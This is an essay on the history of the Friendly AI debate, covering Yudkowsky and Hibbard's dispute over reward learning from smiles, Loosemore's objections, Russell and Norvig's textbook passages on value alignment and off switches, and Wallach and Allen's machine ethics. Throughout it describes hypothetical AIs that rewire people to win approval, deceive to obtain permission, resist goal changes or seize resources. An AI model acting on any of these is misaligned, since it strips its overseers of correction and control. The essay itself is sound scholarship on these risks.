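The argument depends mostly on the fourth step, which Yudkowsky supported with arithmetic. A 256-by-256 black-and-white picture has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible pictures. A rule for "smile" classifies each picture as a smile or not, which gives 2^(2^65,536) possible rules. Any realistic set of examples is consistent with an enormous number of these rules, and only some of them exclude a molecular smiley face. The examples alone don't determine which rule the programmers had in mind, so the choice depends on how the program generalises.

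He illustrated the danger with a story about the US Army, which wanted a neural network that could spot camouflaged tanks. Researchers took 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone. They trained the network on half of each set, and it then classified the other half perfectly. The Pentagon tested the network on its own photographs and found it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, and the network had learned to recognise the weather.

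Yudkowsky admitted that he had never found a first-hand source for the story, and *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* says in a note that it may be apocryphal. Colin Allen, in his published response to that chapter, complained that it "hardly enlightens". The story is weak evidence, but it clearly shows how a program can pass every test its makers thought of and still have learned the wrong thing.

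### Hibbard's defence and the two-layer design

Yudkowsky circulated a draft of the chapter in June 2006, and Hibbard complained the next day that it was unfair to him. He said he had never proposed using the army's kind of neural network. He argued that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, programs would recognise human expressions better than people do, and tiny pictures would not fool them. He also wanted Yudkowsky to criticise his newer work.

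Hibbard (2006) put the defence more sharply in *Reply to AIRisk*. He wrote that reinforcement learning is a general framework that separates a machine's motives from its means of achieving them, and that Yudkowsky had confused it with one primitive algorithm. He also objected that the example assumed a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy yet unable to tell a tiny smiley face from a human face. He called this a contradiction that showed a "preference for drama over reason".

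Yudkowsky answered that a network the size of a galaxy would have made the same mistake if it had been trained on the same tank photographs. He argued that the mistake would look foolish only to someone who knew what the programmers wanted. He wrote that nobody submits the code to the AI for approval, because "The AI *is* the code".

A week later, Yudkowsky distinguished two abilities that Hibbard's argument had merged. A computer can trivially tell two pictures apart by checking whether their pixels match. Classifying them as a person would is much harder, because the categories depend on that person's purposes. A superintelligence would certainly notice the difference between a molecular smiley face and a smiling woman, but it might still count both as smiles, just as people say the Mona Lisa is smiling although she is made of paint.

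This resolves the alleged contradiction, because the machine in the example makes no mistake about the world. It also weakens Hibbard's claim that the tank story does not apply to reinforcement learning. He was right that the framework does not require the army's algorithm, but in his 2001 column he told engineers to train a recogniser on examples and then freeze it, which is the step that went wrong with the tanks. Any other reinforcement learner also needs some way to determine when the reward is due, and that can go wrong for the same reason.

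In the same message, Yudkowsky answered a question Hibbard had asked five days earlier, whether reinforcement learning must fail at intelligence or at friendliness. Yudkowsky said he was arguing about friendliness but doubted that the method was adequate for intelligence either. Hibbard replied that a machine that isn't intelligent isn't a threat. His reply pointed to a tension in Yudkowsky's position, though it is consistent to doubt that a design will work and still warn what would happen if it did.

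By then Hibbard had given up hard-wiring. His 2004 symposium paper, *Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research*, proposed two layers of learning. The first learns to recognise people and their happiness, and is rewarded by agreement from the people it currently recognises. The second learns how to act, and is rewarded by happiness as the first layer defines it. The recogniser thus keeps learning from people instead of relying permanently on its first set of examples.

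Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference. He wrote that the machine would make tiny speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" instead of tiny faces, since the speakers might count as human agreement. In *Magical Categories*, he imagined it mass-producing whatever it classified as programmers saying "Yes, that's happiness!" about hydrogen atoms, which are easy to make.

Hibbard had answered the speakers by appealing to human consensus. People agree about categories well enough to understand one another, and almost everyone would deny that a molecular smiley face is a human being. He wrote that a sufficiently intelligent machine would learn to classify as people do "if its reinforcement value for learning classifications is to agree with humans". That condition largely supports Yudkowsky's argument, because the machine must already value agreement with humans, so somebody has to specify in advance what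 counts as agreement and who counts as human.

Still, Yudkowsky was too quick to treat the two designs as equivalent. People cannot correct a frozen recogniser's bad categories once the machine is running, but the two-layer design lets them reject strange new cases as they arise, at least while the machine still depends on them for agreement. That period might last for years if machine intelligence grows slowly, as Hibbard expected, so the design reduces the danger on his forecast. It does very little on Yudkowsky's, in which intelligence grows in hours and the correction comes too late.

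Hibbard and Yudkowsky also argued about fair quotation. Hibbard asked Yudkowsky to drop the 2001 passage, which Hibbard now partly repudiated, and to cite his 2004 paper instead. Yudkowsky refused because he thought the older passage was clearer for outside readers, but he promised a footnote. The chapter's 2012 reprint has one, which links to Hibbard's reply and describes the two layers. Yudkowsky had justified his choice by saying that the passage came from "a peer-reviewed AI journal". That was a generous description, since the passage appeared in a column that opened by saying it was not about visualization, its usual subject. Hibbard had spent much of 2003 arguing against *Creating Friendly AI*, and in the same exchange Yudkowsky said he could not think offhand of any positive proposal in it that he would still call correct.

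### What Hibbard changed his mind about

*Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (Muehlhauser and Hibbard, 2012), published in April 2012, is a conversation between Hibbard, by then an emeritus senior scientist at Wisconsin, and Muehlhauser, the Singularity Institute's executive director. That September, in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) admitted he had been mistaken, because an AI rewarded for people's long-term life satisfaction would modify people to make them easier to satisfy. He credited the general point to the AI researchers Marcus Hutter and Daniel Dewey, who had described it as a problem with reinforcement learning. He said that his 2012 conference paper, "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors", replaced the idea he had published in 2001, 2004 and 2008.

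Hibbard did not credit Yudkowsky with the correction. He maintained that the argument about smiling faces was wrong and called it "moot" now that he had identified the true error. Yet Yudkowsky's 2003 reply to the draft law had included the example of a drug that keeps people euphoric, and in *Magical Categories* he wrote that even a machine that had learned exactly the right concept of a human smile would wire people's faces into permanent smiles. Hibbard had come to accept the criticism about altering people while still rejecting the one about bad categories.

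Hibbard (2015) then tried to fix the fault in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, a free online book first released in 2014. He proposed a utility function that judges outcomes at one time from the viewpoint of people at another. Suppose that an AI considers altering everybody next year so that they are content with very little. The altered people would approve, but people as they were before the change would probably object, so the plan would score badly if judged by their values. This removes the incentive that Hibbard had overlooked in 2001. It also makes the result depend heavily on how accurately the AI has learned people's values, so the old problem of categories remains.

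Elsewhere in the book, Hibbard now expressed values as utility functions, the standard language of Yudkowsky's later writing, and described Yudkowsky's 2001 document as at the forefront of warnings about machines whose instructions leave out social norms. He still believed that machines should learn human values from people, because no set of rules can describe those values adequately. The Institute had hoped for mathematical proof of safety, but he proposed estimating the probability of failure and minimizing it.

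Hibbard also kept his earlier political concerns. In one of the book's examples, a company called Omniscience runs an AI that serves as everyone's electronic companion and understands society better than any person can. The chief executive gives up trying to direct it and simply tells it to maximise profits. In 2003 Hibbard had worried that a company would get what it asked for at everyone else's expense. The new example adds Yudkowsky's worry that the people giving the instruction do not understand its consequences.

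The book's title page lists MIRI, the renamed Singularity Institute, as one of Hibbard's affiliations, below the University of Wisconsin. The book is therefore less of an outsider's judgement than his 2003 critique. But it still defends learned values and treats politics as part of the problem, so he had not simply adopted the Institute's view.

### Goertzel's premises and Waser's benevolence

Goertzel, who had endorsed *Creating Friendly AI* in 2001, came to reject the conclusion that the Institute drew from it. Goertzel (2010) reconstructed the Institute's argument in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*. According to that argument, an advanced AI built without a provably Friendly design will probably improve itself very fast. It will probably become one of the many possible minds whose goals do not fit humanity's complex and fragile values, and such a mind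 will probably not keep people around. Goertzel thought the argument made sense if one accepted its premises, but he did not accept them. Each "probably" needs its own support, so someone can agree that the danger is possible and still find the Institute far too confident.

The AI researcher Mark Waser objected in "Rational Universal Benevolence", a 2011 conference paper, that Friendly AI made humanity's future depend on one untested scheme and divided the universe into us and them. He also pointed out that it relied on calculating humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, which nobody knew how to do. He proposed universal benevolence as the goal instead, and based it on game theory and evolutionary ethics.

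Waser was right that the method was missing, and Yudkowsky himself had said that his essay left out the technical side. But universal benevolence may be no easier to build. In 2003, Hibbard had already argued against "universal altruism" as an AI's goal. He wrote that a machine cannot understand such a phrase until it has learned a great deal, and that it needs values to guide that learning. The phrase also leaves difficult trade-offs unsettled, because no behaviour gives everyone what they want. A goal broader than human welfare might also lead the machine to harm people for the sake of something else, and he refused to support any design that allowed this.

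The first two of these points count against Waser as much as against the Institute. The last depends on what one thinks people are owed, and someone who thinks it wrong to favour humans may accept the risk. Game theory helps only a little. It can explain why agents cooperate when they expect to meet again and can reward or punish one another, but a superintelligence with nothing to gain or fear from people would not have that reason to be kind to them.

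### Loosemore's incoherent machine

In 2014 the AI researcher Richard Loosemore revived Hibbard's charge of contradiction and applied it to a range of AI disaster stories. *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* discussed Yudkowsky's smiling-faces example alongside the "Maverick Nanny", an AI that is supposed to make people happy and puts everyone on a dopamine drip. Loosemore quoted Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter and a 2011 paper, so he was attacking the later argument about literal goals rather than the 2001 design.

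Loosemore found it incoherent to suppose that a machine could be clever enough to be unstoppable and also believe that benevolence might mean forcing people into something violently against their will. People would call a human with that belief insane. He blamed the incoherence on what he called the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility, under which the machine in these stories must treat its conclusion about happiness as beyond question, even when its own designers object. He argued that an intelligent machine would know that its concepts are imprecise, that its evidence may change and that its reasoning can go wrong. He expected a real machine to notice this flaw in its design and correct it, probably becoming safer in the process.

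Yudkowsky's best answer is in the 2011 paper, from which Loosemore quoted at length. He argues that no agent exists apart from the AI's code, though people imagine a ghost in the machine, a sensible agent that receives the code as instructions and may decide to reinterpret them. The machine can know that its designers would be horrified by a dopamine drip, and can hold that belief with suitable caution, while its goal gives their horror no weight. It need not believe that the drip is benevolent, and doubt about facts would not make it want to do what its designers meant.

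The charge of incoherence can be answered. Loosemore's machine would correct itself only if it already cared about the mismatch between its goal and its designers' intentions, and he had not shown that intelligence alone would make it care.

Loosemore's argument about design was stronger. Engineers could add code that makes the machine ask its programmers before it acts. Yudkowsky called this an extremely good idea, but warned that a machine told to maximise the programmers' satisfaction with its code might rewire their brains to make them approve. Loosemore asked why the machine would not check with them before rewiring them. He accused Yudkowsky of slipping in an assumption that efficiency overrides every other rule, when a designer could easily rank it lower.

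The two men were describing different machines. Yudkowsky's tries to increase approval, and rewiring is one way to do that. Loosemore's must get permission before every action, including any that affects the programmers. If this requirement works as intended, the second machine does not make this mistake. Someone must still define what counts as an action and as honest permission, and make sure that the machine cannot get permission by misleading people. Loosemore called a change in the order of priorities "trivial", but these definitions raise the same problem of categories that Hibbard faced with smiles.

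He also questioned whether future machines would resemble the logic-based systems that he thought the stories assumed. He favoured designs in which many weak constraints jointly influence every decision, so that no single faulty goal can take over. He wrote that nobody had built a complete intelligence of either kind, but that about seven billion examples of his preferred kind already existed as human beings. Humans show that minds of that general type can be intelligent and flexible. They are weaker evidence that such minds would be safe, because some people are ruthless, and the kindness of the others depends on evolved human mechanisms that *What is Friendly AI?* had warned would not appear in source code by themselves.

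## Russell and Norvig's textbook

*Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* is the leading textbook on AI. Its authors are Stuart Russell, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and Peter Norvig, who became Google's director of research. They introduced readers to Friendly AI in the third edition (2009). According to *AGI and Friendly AI in the dominant AI textbook* (2011), a post on the discussion site LessWrong, 1,200 universities used the book. Many students must have come across the term there without having heard of the Singularity Institute.

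### From the first edition to the third

Russell and Norvig were asking where AI might lead before Yudkowsky published anything on the subject. Russell recalled in *Human Compatible*, a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, that the first edition of their textbook, from the mid-1990s, had a section on what would happen if the field succeeded. In *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*, a set of slides from 2014 or later, he quotes a passage on the same question. The passage compares AI researchers with the literary theorists in a David Lodge novel who have no answer when somebody asks, "What if you were right?" It also mentions two futurists, Edward Fredkin and Hans Moravec, who had suggested that humanity's survival might seem less important once it had created higher intelligences. The passage ends, "Something to think about, anyway."

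The second edition (2003) covers risk in chapter 26, *Philosophical Foundations*. Most of the chapter is about whether machines can think, but section 26.3 is about whether anyone should build AI at all. Russell and Norvig wrote that if AI's effects were more likely to be bad than good, researchers would have a moral responsibility to redirect their work. They listed six risks. People might lose their jobs, have too much or too little leisure, lose their sense of being unique, or lose some of their privacy rights. AI systems might also make it harder to hold anyone accountable, and the success of AI might mean the end of the human race.

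The book therefore listed human extinction as a risk before it discussed Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter. In the third edition, Russell and Norvig replaced the risk to privacy with the broader risk that people might use AI for undesirable ends. They gave each of the first five risks one or two paragraphs, and extinction about three and a half pages.

The third edition also mentions Friendly AI in its first chapter, on page 27. Russell and Norvig describe researchers who wanted to return to the field's early ambition of building machines that think, learn and create. Some of them worked on artificial general intelligence (AGI), the search for a universal algorithm for learning and acting in any environment. "Guaranteeing that what we create is really Friendly AI is also a concern", the authors add, citing Yudkowsky's chapter and a 2008 paper by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. Russell and Norvig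 capitalize "Friendly" but don't define the term until chapter 26. They state the concern in their own voice and treat it as ordinary professional business, whereas McCullagh's unnamed researcher had called it worthless speculation eight years earlier.

The full discussion comes in the philosophy chapter, the twenty-sixth of 27, which a course short of time might never reach. Still, the topic fits reasonably well there. In that chapter of the second edition, Russell and Norvig wrote that they wanted programs that behave intelligently and did not mind whether other people called the intelligence real or simulated. Friendly AI also sets that question aside, because a machine that takes people apart for their atoms would be just as dangerous if it were unconscious.

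### Three ways to do harm

Russell and Norvig ask whether an AI system is more dangerous than ordinary software and examine three sources of risk. The first is faulty *state estimation*, which is how a system uses its sensors to work out what is happening in the world. A missile defence system might detect an attack that isn't there and launch a counterattack that kills billions. This can happen even if the system's goals are sound, and engineers can reduce the danger in familiar ways, such as requiring a second sensor to confirm the attack.

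The second is a badly chosen utility function. Russell and Norvig imagine designers who tell a machine to minimise human suffering, expressed as a reward that adds up over time. People will find ways to suffer even in paradise, so the machine's best course is to kill everybody as soon as possible.

The arithmetic shows how this happens. An additive reward function gives each year a reward *r* and adds the years together, usually counting later years for less:

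U = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here γ is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1. Russell and Norvig give no figures, so the ones that follow are only an illustration. Suppose that γ is 0.95 and that humanity suffers one unit a year forever. The total is

−1 − 0.95 − 0.95² − … = −1 ÷ (1 − 0.95) = −20

Suppose that killing everyone causes five units of suffering at once and none afterwards. The total is then −5, so the machine prefers to kill everyone. Waiting a year would lower the total to −1 − (0.95 × 5) = −5.75, so the machine would do it immediately.

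Even a machine that could halve human suffering forever would score −10 for doing so, which is worse than the −5 for killing everyone. It would have a reason to leave people alive only if it could bring suffering below a quarter of a unit a year. With a discount factor of 0.75, endless suffering totals only −4 and the machine spares everyone, so in this example a machine that gives more weight to the future is more dangerous.

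The machine has reasoned correctly and done what its designers asked, but they asked for the wrong thing. Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter calls this philosophical failure. In technical failure, by contrast, the machine does not do what its designers think they programmed it to do. His example was smiling faces.

Designers could repair the function by also counting what is good in life. If each year brought two units of good along with its unit of suffering, keeping people alive would total +20. But the machine would still ignore anything that neither term covers, as in Yudkowsky's example of the utility function with 245 parts. Russell later wrote in his slides that when designers leave out some human values, the plan that scores best often pushes those values to extremes. The suffering-minimiser, for example, has no term for human life and sets the number of living humans to zero.

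Russell and Norvig's third source of risk is learning, which might lead a system to behave in ways nobody intended. They consider this the most serious of the three and the only one unique to AI. To support this, they quote Good's 1965 argument about the intelligence explosion, including his condition that the first ultraintelligent machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". One reader of the LessWrong post had never noticed those words, and pointed out that the Singularity Institute's page about the singularity had omitted them.

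But drifting goals and growing intelligence are different dangers, since either can occur without the other. Yudkowsky's car-painting AI is frightening because its goal stays fixed even when its makers want it to change. The programs in Russell and Norvig's closing examples also keep the goals they were given. The textbook reports Omohundro's hypothesis that even an innocuous chess program could threaten society, and Marvin Minsky's suggestion that a program built to solve the Riemann Hypothesis might take over the earth's resources to build more powerful computers. Yudkowsky had used the same mathematical problem in 2001. Both programs are better examples of the second source of risk, greatly enlarged by self-improvement, than of the third.

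Russell and Norvig conclude that a program that can learn and alter itself needs safeguards, even if it is only meant to play chess. Yudkowsky would have agreed about the danger, but he would probably have objected to the word "safeguards" if it meant restraints added to a machine whose goals were already wrong.

### Comparing the paragraph with Yudkowsky's chapter

Russell and Norvig give Friendly AI one long paragraph, between their passages on Asimov's laws and the chess program. They cite only Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter, by then his preferred introduction to the subject, and say it explains in more detail how to design a Friendly AI. The chapter contains much less about design than this suggests, and does not define Friendly AI until its fifth section.

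Russell and Norvig define friendliness as "a desire not to harm humans". In the chapter, Yudkowsky uses the term for the knowledge needed to create a powerful AI with a chosen target, and for the AI that results. His 2001 definition included benefit as well as the absence of harm. A machine that did nothing could satisfy Russell and Norvig's version, which is even narrower than Asimov's First Law, since that law also forbids a robot to let people come to harm through inaction. Their definition also has trouble with their own example of a machine that hates human suffering, which sounds very much like one that desires not to harm humans but kills everybody. Whether "harm" rules this out depends on how the designers define the word, the problem the definition was supposed to settle.

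The word "desire" is a smaller fault. It suggests a human feeling, but in a textbook about agents with utility functions it can be shorthand for whatever the agent tries to bring about. Yudkowsky himself had told McCullagh that Friendliness is what the AI wants to do.

Russell and Norvig then accurately report Yudkowsky's view that designers should build friendliness in from the start, and should recognise that their designs may be flawed and that the robot will learn and evolve. In his chapter, he warns against adding Friendliness to a finished AI and against overconfidence among designers.

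Russell and Norvig then infer that "the challenge is one of mechanism design". In economics, mechanism design means choosing rules so that people who pursue their own interests, and who know things the designer doesn't, still produce the result the designer wants. A standard example is a sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose a painting is worth £100 to a bidder. If the best rival bid is £80, an honest bid of £100 wins and leaves a gain of £20. A bid of £90 gains the same, and a bid of £70 gains nothing. If the best rival bid is £120, the bidder can win only by paying £20 more than the painting is worth to them. No false bid does better than the honest one, so the auctioneer learns what the painting is worth to people without having to make them more honest.

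Mechanism design, in the economists' sense, is close to the approach Yudkowsky rejected. It takes the participants' wishes as given and sets the rules, as an auctioneer does with bidders, whereas Yudkowsky wanted to choose the AI's wishes. He also assumed that a superintelligence would escape any rules it had a reason to escape, as a bidder might by bribing a rival.

The phrase "checks and balances" has a similar problem. In politics, it describes institutions that can block one another, as when a president vetoes a law and the legislature overrides the veto. Applied to AI, it suggests several machines, or machines and people, that keep each other in line. Yudkowsky's model in the chapter is the civil engineer, who doesn't need to predict whether an arbitrary structure will support a 30-ton vehicle, only to design one bridge that will, and who can allow a margin for error. That analogy supports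 understanding a machine before anyone switches it on, rather than balancing power among machines that are already running.

Read more generously, Russell and Norvig's phrase "a mechanism for evolving AI systems" could mean a dependable process for revising a machine's goals, with ways to catch errors. Yudkowsky had proposed something like this in 2001, when he wanted AIs to treat their goals as uncertain estimates, and his 2004 essay gave a person an off switch. Russell and Norvig also say that the utility functions must remain friendly as the systems change, which describes his aim well.

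### The trouble with a static utility function

Russell and Norvig go on to argue that nobody can simply give a program a static utility function, because circumstances change over time and so do people's desired responses to them. Changing circumstances are not a good reason, because the best action can change while the ranking of outcomes stays the same. Someone who always prefers to stay dry carries an umbrella on wet days and leaves it at home on sunny ones.

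Changing values are a better reason. Russell and Norvig give the example of a super-powerful AI built in 1800 with the prevailing morals of the time, which would now be fighting to re-establish slavery and take the vote away from women. The example probably understates the danger, because a super-powerful machine with those morals would hardly have allowed abolition.

They then consider the alternative of telling the machine how its utility function should evolve. The machine might learn that people think it moral to kill annoying insects, partly because insect brains are so primitive. Since human brains are primitive compared with its own, it might conclude that killing humans is moral too. This is the problem of categories from Yudkowsky's dispute with Hibbard, applied to morality.

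Yudkowsky might have suspected that the machine in this example thinks too much like a person. In the chapter, he describes old magazine covers on which bug-eyed aliens carry off women in torn dresses. When someone objects that a giant insect would prefer other insects, an imaginary illustrator replies that the alien would notice how soft human skin is and re-engineer itself to like it. Yudkowsky answers that the alien could do so but would have no reason to want to. Likewise, an AI would have no reason to extend human rules about insects unless it was designed to learn morality that way. Russell and Norvig's machine is designed that way, so the objection doesn't apply to their example.

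Both examples seem to be Russell and Norvig's own, but they appear in a paragraph that begins by summarizing Yudkowsky, so a student could easily take the rejection of static utility functions as his view. But he thought an agent's resistance to changes in its utility function was disastrous if the function was wrong and desirable if it was right. In the chapter he remarks that he would not knowingly swallow a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he now prefers that people not die, and he wanted a good AI to resist changes to its goals in the same way.

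"Static" can also describe either a machine's aim or the acts it approves of. A machine built on coherent extrapolated volition has a fixed aim, but the acts it approves of change as it learns about people, so one built in 1800 need not have defended slavery. Whether it would have condemned slavery depends on whether the wishes of people in 1800, suitably extrapolated, would have done so.

### Misreading or disagreement

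The first public complaint about the paragraph seems to have come from among the readers who welcomed it. A commenter on the LessWrong post asked where "mechanism design" and "checks and balances" had come from and, after looking up Yudkowsky's chapter, was fairly sure Yudkowsky did not think that was the challenge. Someone replied that the book was an introduction for students new to these ideas, and that the paragraph made more sense if the authors were not trying to get every term technically right.

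The critic was not persuaded, and pointed out that Russell and Norvig had spent five pages explaining mechanism design in section 17.6 and that American students learn about checks and balances in high school. The critic concluded that Russell and Norvig had either misunderstood Yudkowsky or "decided to disagree with him without calling attention to the fact".

The critic's argument is more convincing. Writing for beginners may justify leaving out technical terms, but it does not justify using a term in a different sense from the one the book has already taught. A silent disagreement also fits Russell's later work. In his slides, he proposes machines that learn from people in a game whose equilibrium, the point at which no player gains by changing strategy, is best for humans. This is much closer to mechanism design than anything in Yudkowsky's chapter, although the slides date from 2014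 or later and cannot establish what either author had in mind in 2009.

The critic was inclined to side with the textbook against Yudkowsky, and favoured a coalition of human and machine agents over a single dominant AI because a coalition could recruit a rogue machine that a single AI would have to defeat. The coalition's values would also shift as its members gained and lost influence, so it would have no static utility function. Another reader doubted that a coalition differed much from one machine with a different internal structure. Neither of them pressed the more serious worry that, if the coalition's values follow the balance of power inside it, they will stay humane only while people, or machines that care about people, hold enough of that power.

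### MIRI and Wikipedia

Most of the reaction was positive. One LessWrong reader thought that Friendly AI had just gained a huge amount of legitimacy, "the biggest such boost I can think of". Two years later, MIRI's *Russell and Norvig on Friendly AI* (2013) quoted the paragraph in full on the institute's website. MIRI said it was happy to see its work getting "such mainstream academic exposure", but did not mention that parts of the summary did not fit the chapter well. These responses were understandable but a little overstated, since only one paragraph of the three and a half pages is about Yudkowsky's work. Most of the rest draws on Good, Omohundro, Minsky and the textbook authors' own ideas.

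MIRI also told its readers that Russell had organised a panel on the impacts of AI at IJCAI-13, the 2013 International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence. He spoke alongside Henry Kautz, Joanna Bryson, Anders Sandberg and Sebastian Thrun. The panel is better evidence of Russell's interest than the textbook is, because he raised the subject with fellow researchers at one of their main conferences. It doesn't show that the other speakers shared his concern or accepted Friendly AI.

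Wikipedia's article *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* quoted three sentences from the textbook's paragraph in a version from about September 2014. The editors introduced the quotation by saying that the leading AI textbook "describes the idea". They included the gloss about not harming humans and the references to mechanism design and checks and balances, but stopped just before the argument against static utility functions. Readers of the article therefore saw Russell and Norvig's interpretation presented as Yudkowsky's proposal.

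The article's own wording was more accurate. It described Friendly AI as a hypothetical general AI that would have a positive effect on humanity, and traced the term to Yudkowsky's discussion of superintelligent agents that reliably implement human values. It listed his 2008 chapter under further reading, with a note that wrongly gave the chapter as the origin of the term, which was seven years older. The textbook was more prestigious and easier to quote, and the editors used its account of a text they could have quoted directly.

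Wikipedia continued to rely on the textbook for the wider subject. A May 2023 copy of its article *Existential risk from artificial general intelligence* has a general argument under the heading "The three difficulties", which opens with Russell and Norvig's book and calls it the standard undergraduate text.

### The fourth edition

While Russell was working on the next edition, the NZ Herald reported that he admitted he and Norvig had "got it all wrong". The fourth edition of *Artificial Intelligence* (2020) explains what he meant. Russell and Norvig describe a "standard model" of AI in which people give the machine a complete objective and the machine pursues it. They think this is probably the wrong model for the long run, and they regret that almost all the technical material in the book still depends on it.

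The fourth edition introduces the problem in section 1.1.5, "Beneficial machines". Russell and Norvig point out that a self-driving car whose only objective was safety would never leave the garage. A chess machine intelligent enough to act beyond the board might hypnotise or blackmail its opponent, or hijack extra computing power, because its only objective is to win. They call the task of matching a machine's objectives to people's true preferences the *value alignment problem*. In these introductory passages, the term replaces "Friendly AI", which appeared in the first chapter of the third edition.

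Russell and Norvig cite Yudkowsky in section 1.5, together with Omohundro, for the concern that creating superintelligence "might be a bad idea". This summary is misleading, because Yudkowsky wanted to create a superintelligence, and the title of his chapter puts "positive" before "negative". They present him as one contributor to a much older worry, noting that Alan Turing said in 1951 that he expected machines to take control, and that the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that we must be sure the purpose we put into a machine is the one we really want.

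Russell and Norvig's solution is to build a machine that pursues human objectives while knowing that it is uncertain what they are. Such a machine has a reason to ask permission and to let people switch it off. The suffering example, again with invented numbers, shows why. Killing everyone improves the machine's total by 15, from −20 to −5, if suffering is all that people care about. Suppose that the machine is 99 per cent sure of this but thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that people also value their lives, in which case the killing would cost 1,000. Acting at once has an expected value of

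0.99 × 15 − 0.01 × 1,000 = 4.85

If the machine asks first, it can drop the plan when people object, which raises the expected value to 0.99 × 15 = 14.85. A completely certain machine would gain nothing by asking, because the expected value would be 15 either way.

The calculation assumes that people answer correctly, that little is lost by asking, and that the machine cannot influence the answer. If the loss from asking exceeded 10 units, this machine would go ahead without permission. The machine must also be uncertain about the right thing, since one that was certain people don't value their lives would never ask whether they do. Russell and Norvig acknowledge in chapter 27 the related difficulties that human choices are a poor guide to human preferences and that those preferences may not be consistent.

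This design largely removes the third edition's dilemma about static utility functions, because the machine's aim stays fixed while its estimate of what people want can change. It also resembles Yudkowsky's probabilistic goals of 2001. The person who posted the new passages on LessWrong thought the main change was in tone, because Russell and Norvig had mostly reported what Good, Yudkowsky and Omohundro said in the 2009 edition and now spoke for themselves. That is a little unfair to the third edition, where the suffering example and the AI of 1800 were already their own arguments.

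## Wallach and Allen's work on machine ethics

Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen discussed Friendly AI near the end of *Moral Machines* (Oxford University Press, 2009), their book on how to build such machines. Wallach (2010) called it the first book to map the field of machine ethics. Wallach was a consultant and a scholar at Yale University's bioethics centre. Allen, a philosopher at Indiana University, was best known for his work on animal minds.

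Allen was interested in machine ethics before the term Friendly AI existed. In a Carnegie Council podcast from about April 2022, he recalled reading a remark by one of AI's pioneers that the field needed philosophers to explain how to build machines that act ethically. He looked for existing work, found very little, and in 2000 published a paper on artificial moral agents with two co-authors. Wallach told the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019) that he had become chair of a Yale working group on technology and ethics. Nick Bostrom, later an editor of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, had helped start the group.

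### Three ways to build a moral machine

Wallach and Allen began with existing machines, such as the power plant software that started shutdown procedures during the American blackout of 2003 and left people almost no time to intervene. They argued that as machines meet more situations their designers did not foresee, engineers will have to make them take moral considerations into account. They called a machine that does this an *artificial moral agent*, which need not be conscious or deserve blame. They thought a machine could make acceptable moral decisions without deserving credit for them, just as a chess program can win a tournament without deserving credit for the win.

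Wallach and Allen placed machines on a chart with two axes, autonomy and sensitivity to moral considerations. A hammer has neither, and a thermostat has very little of either. Further along the axes they marked three levels. A machine has *operational morality* if its designers can foresee nearly every situation and program a response to each. It has *functional morality* if they can't and the machine must weigh moral considerations by some procedure of its own. The highest level is *full moral agency*. They wrote mostly about functional morality, which they thought engineers could begin to build.

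A *top-down* design starts from an explicit moral theory or set of rules. A utilitarian machine, for instance, would predict how each available action would affect everybody's welfare and choose the one with the greatest total benefit. But an action's consequences have no obvious end, and a robot may have only seconds to decide. Wallach and Allen concluded that top-down theorising was "computationally unworkable for real-time decisions".

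One academic reviewer thought Wallach and Allen had given up too soon, and cited a program by Luís Moniz Pereira and Ari Saptawijaya. The program applies a single principle to each case, the principle of double effect, which sometimes permits harm as a side effect but not as a means. The principle is drawn from people's judgements about runaway trolleys. Most people would divert a trolley away from five people and towards one, but would not push a man in front of it to save the five. The program can also state its reasons. It answers the complaint about speed, but only for a narrow class of decisions.

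A *bottom-up* design learns from examples, much as a child does, or evolves its behaviour over many generations of programs. Allen later gave the example of Delphi, a program that the Allen Institute for AI (no connection with him) trained on people's moral judgements and put online in 2021. Users typed in a situation and received a verdict. Delphi's verdicts were against mashing potatoes "violently" to feed one's children, and in favour of committing genocide to save a certain number of people. It had learned which words tend to go with disapproval, and had no principle to check its verdicts against.

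Wallach and Allen therefore favoured a *hybrid* of the two. A program by Michael Anderson, Susan Anderson and Chris Armen shows how one might work. The designers supply the duties that medical ethicists commonly use, such as avoiding harm and respecting a patient's choices. The program then uses experts' verdicts on particular cases to infer how to weigh these duties when they conflict. Allen found the method interesting but thought it described the dilemmas in too little detail, and he had doubts about its notion of moral expertise.

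Yudkowsky also rejected lists of rules, because he worried that a powerful machine would apply its rules perfectly and sacrifice everything the rules left out. Wallach and Allen had worried instead that a machine could not apply a moral theory in time, or that no consistent theory would match people's intuitions.

All three approaches address what Yudkowsky called content and acquisition, but not structure, which preserves an AI's goal of learning what is right as it rewrites itself. Omitting structure is reasonable for a hospital robot that cannot rewrite itself, but would be a serious omission for a machine that can.

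### The last chapter of *Moral Machines*

Friendly AI appears in the final chapter, on dangers, rights and responsibilities. The chapter opens on page 189 with invented headlines, including "Nobel Prize in Literature Awarded to IBM's Deep-Bluedora". Wallach and Allen then report Kurzweil and Moravec's predictions that computers will match human intelligence between 2020 and 2050. They note that these dates depend on a computational theory of mind and on continued growth in computing power. They also complain that there is very little work on giving machines moral faculties compared with the "flood of writing" about speculative futures.

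Wallach described the chapter as having three parts. One covers the singularity and the challenge of ensuring that machines at least as intelligent as people will be friendly to human concerns. The others cover legal responsibility and rights, and public policy. The part on responsibility begins on page 197, so the introduction and the discussion of the singularity together take up about eight pages of a book of more than 215. The chapter's opening sentence shows Wallach and Allen's priorities: "Autonomous (ro)bots aren't going to attempt a global takeover any time soon." In the next sentence, they say that (ro)bots are already causing harm. Wallach explained in Philosophy Now's *The Challenge of Moral Machines* that he and Allen coined "(ro)bots" to cover both physical robots and programs that roam computer networks.

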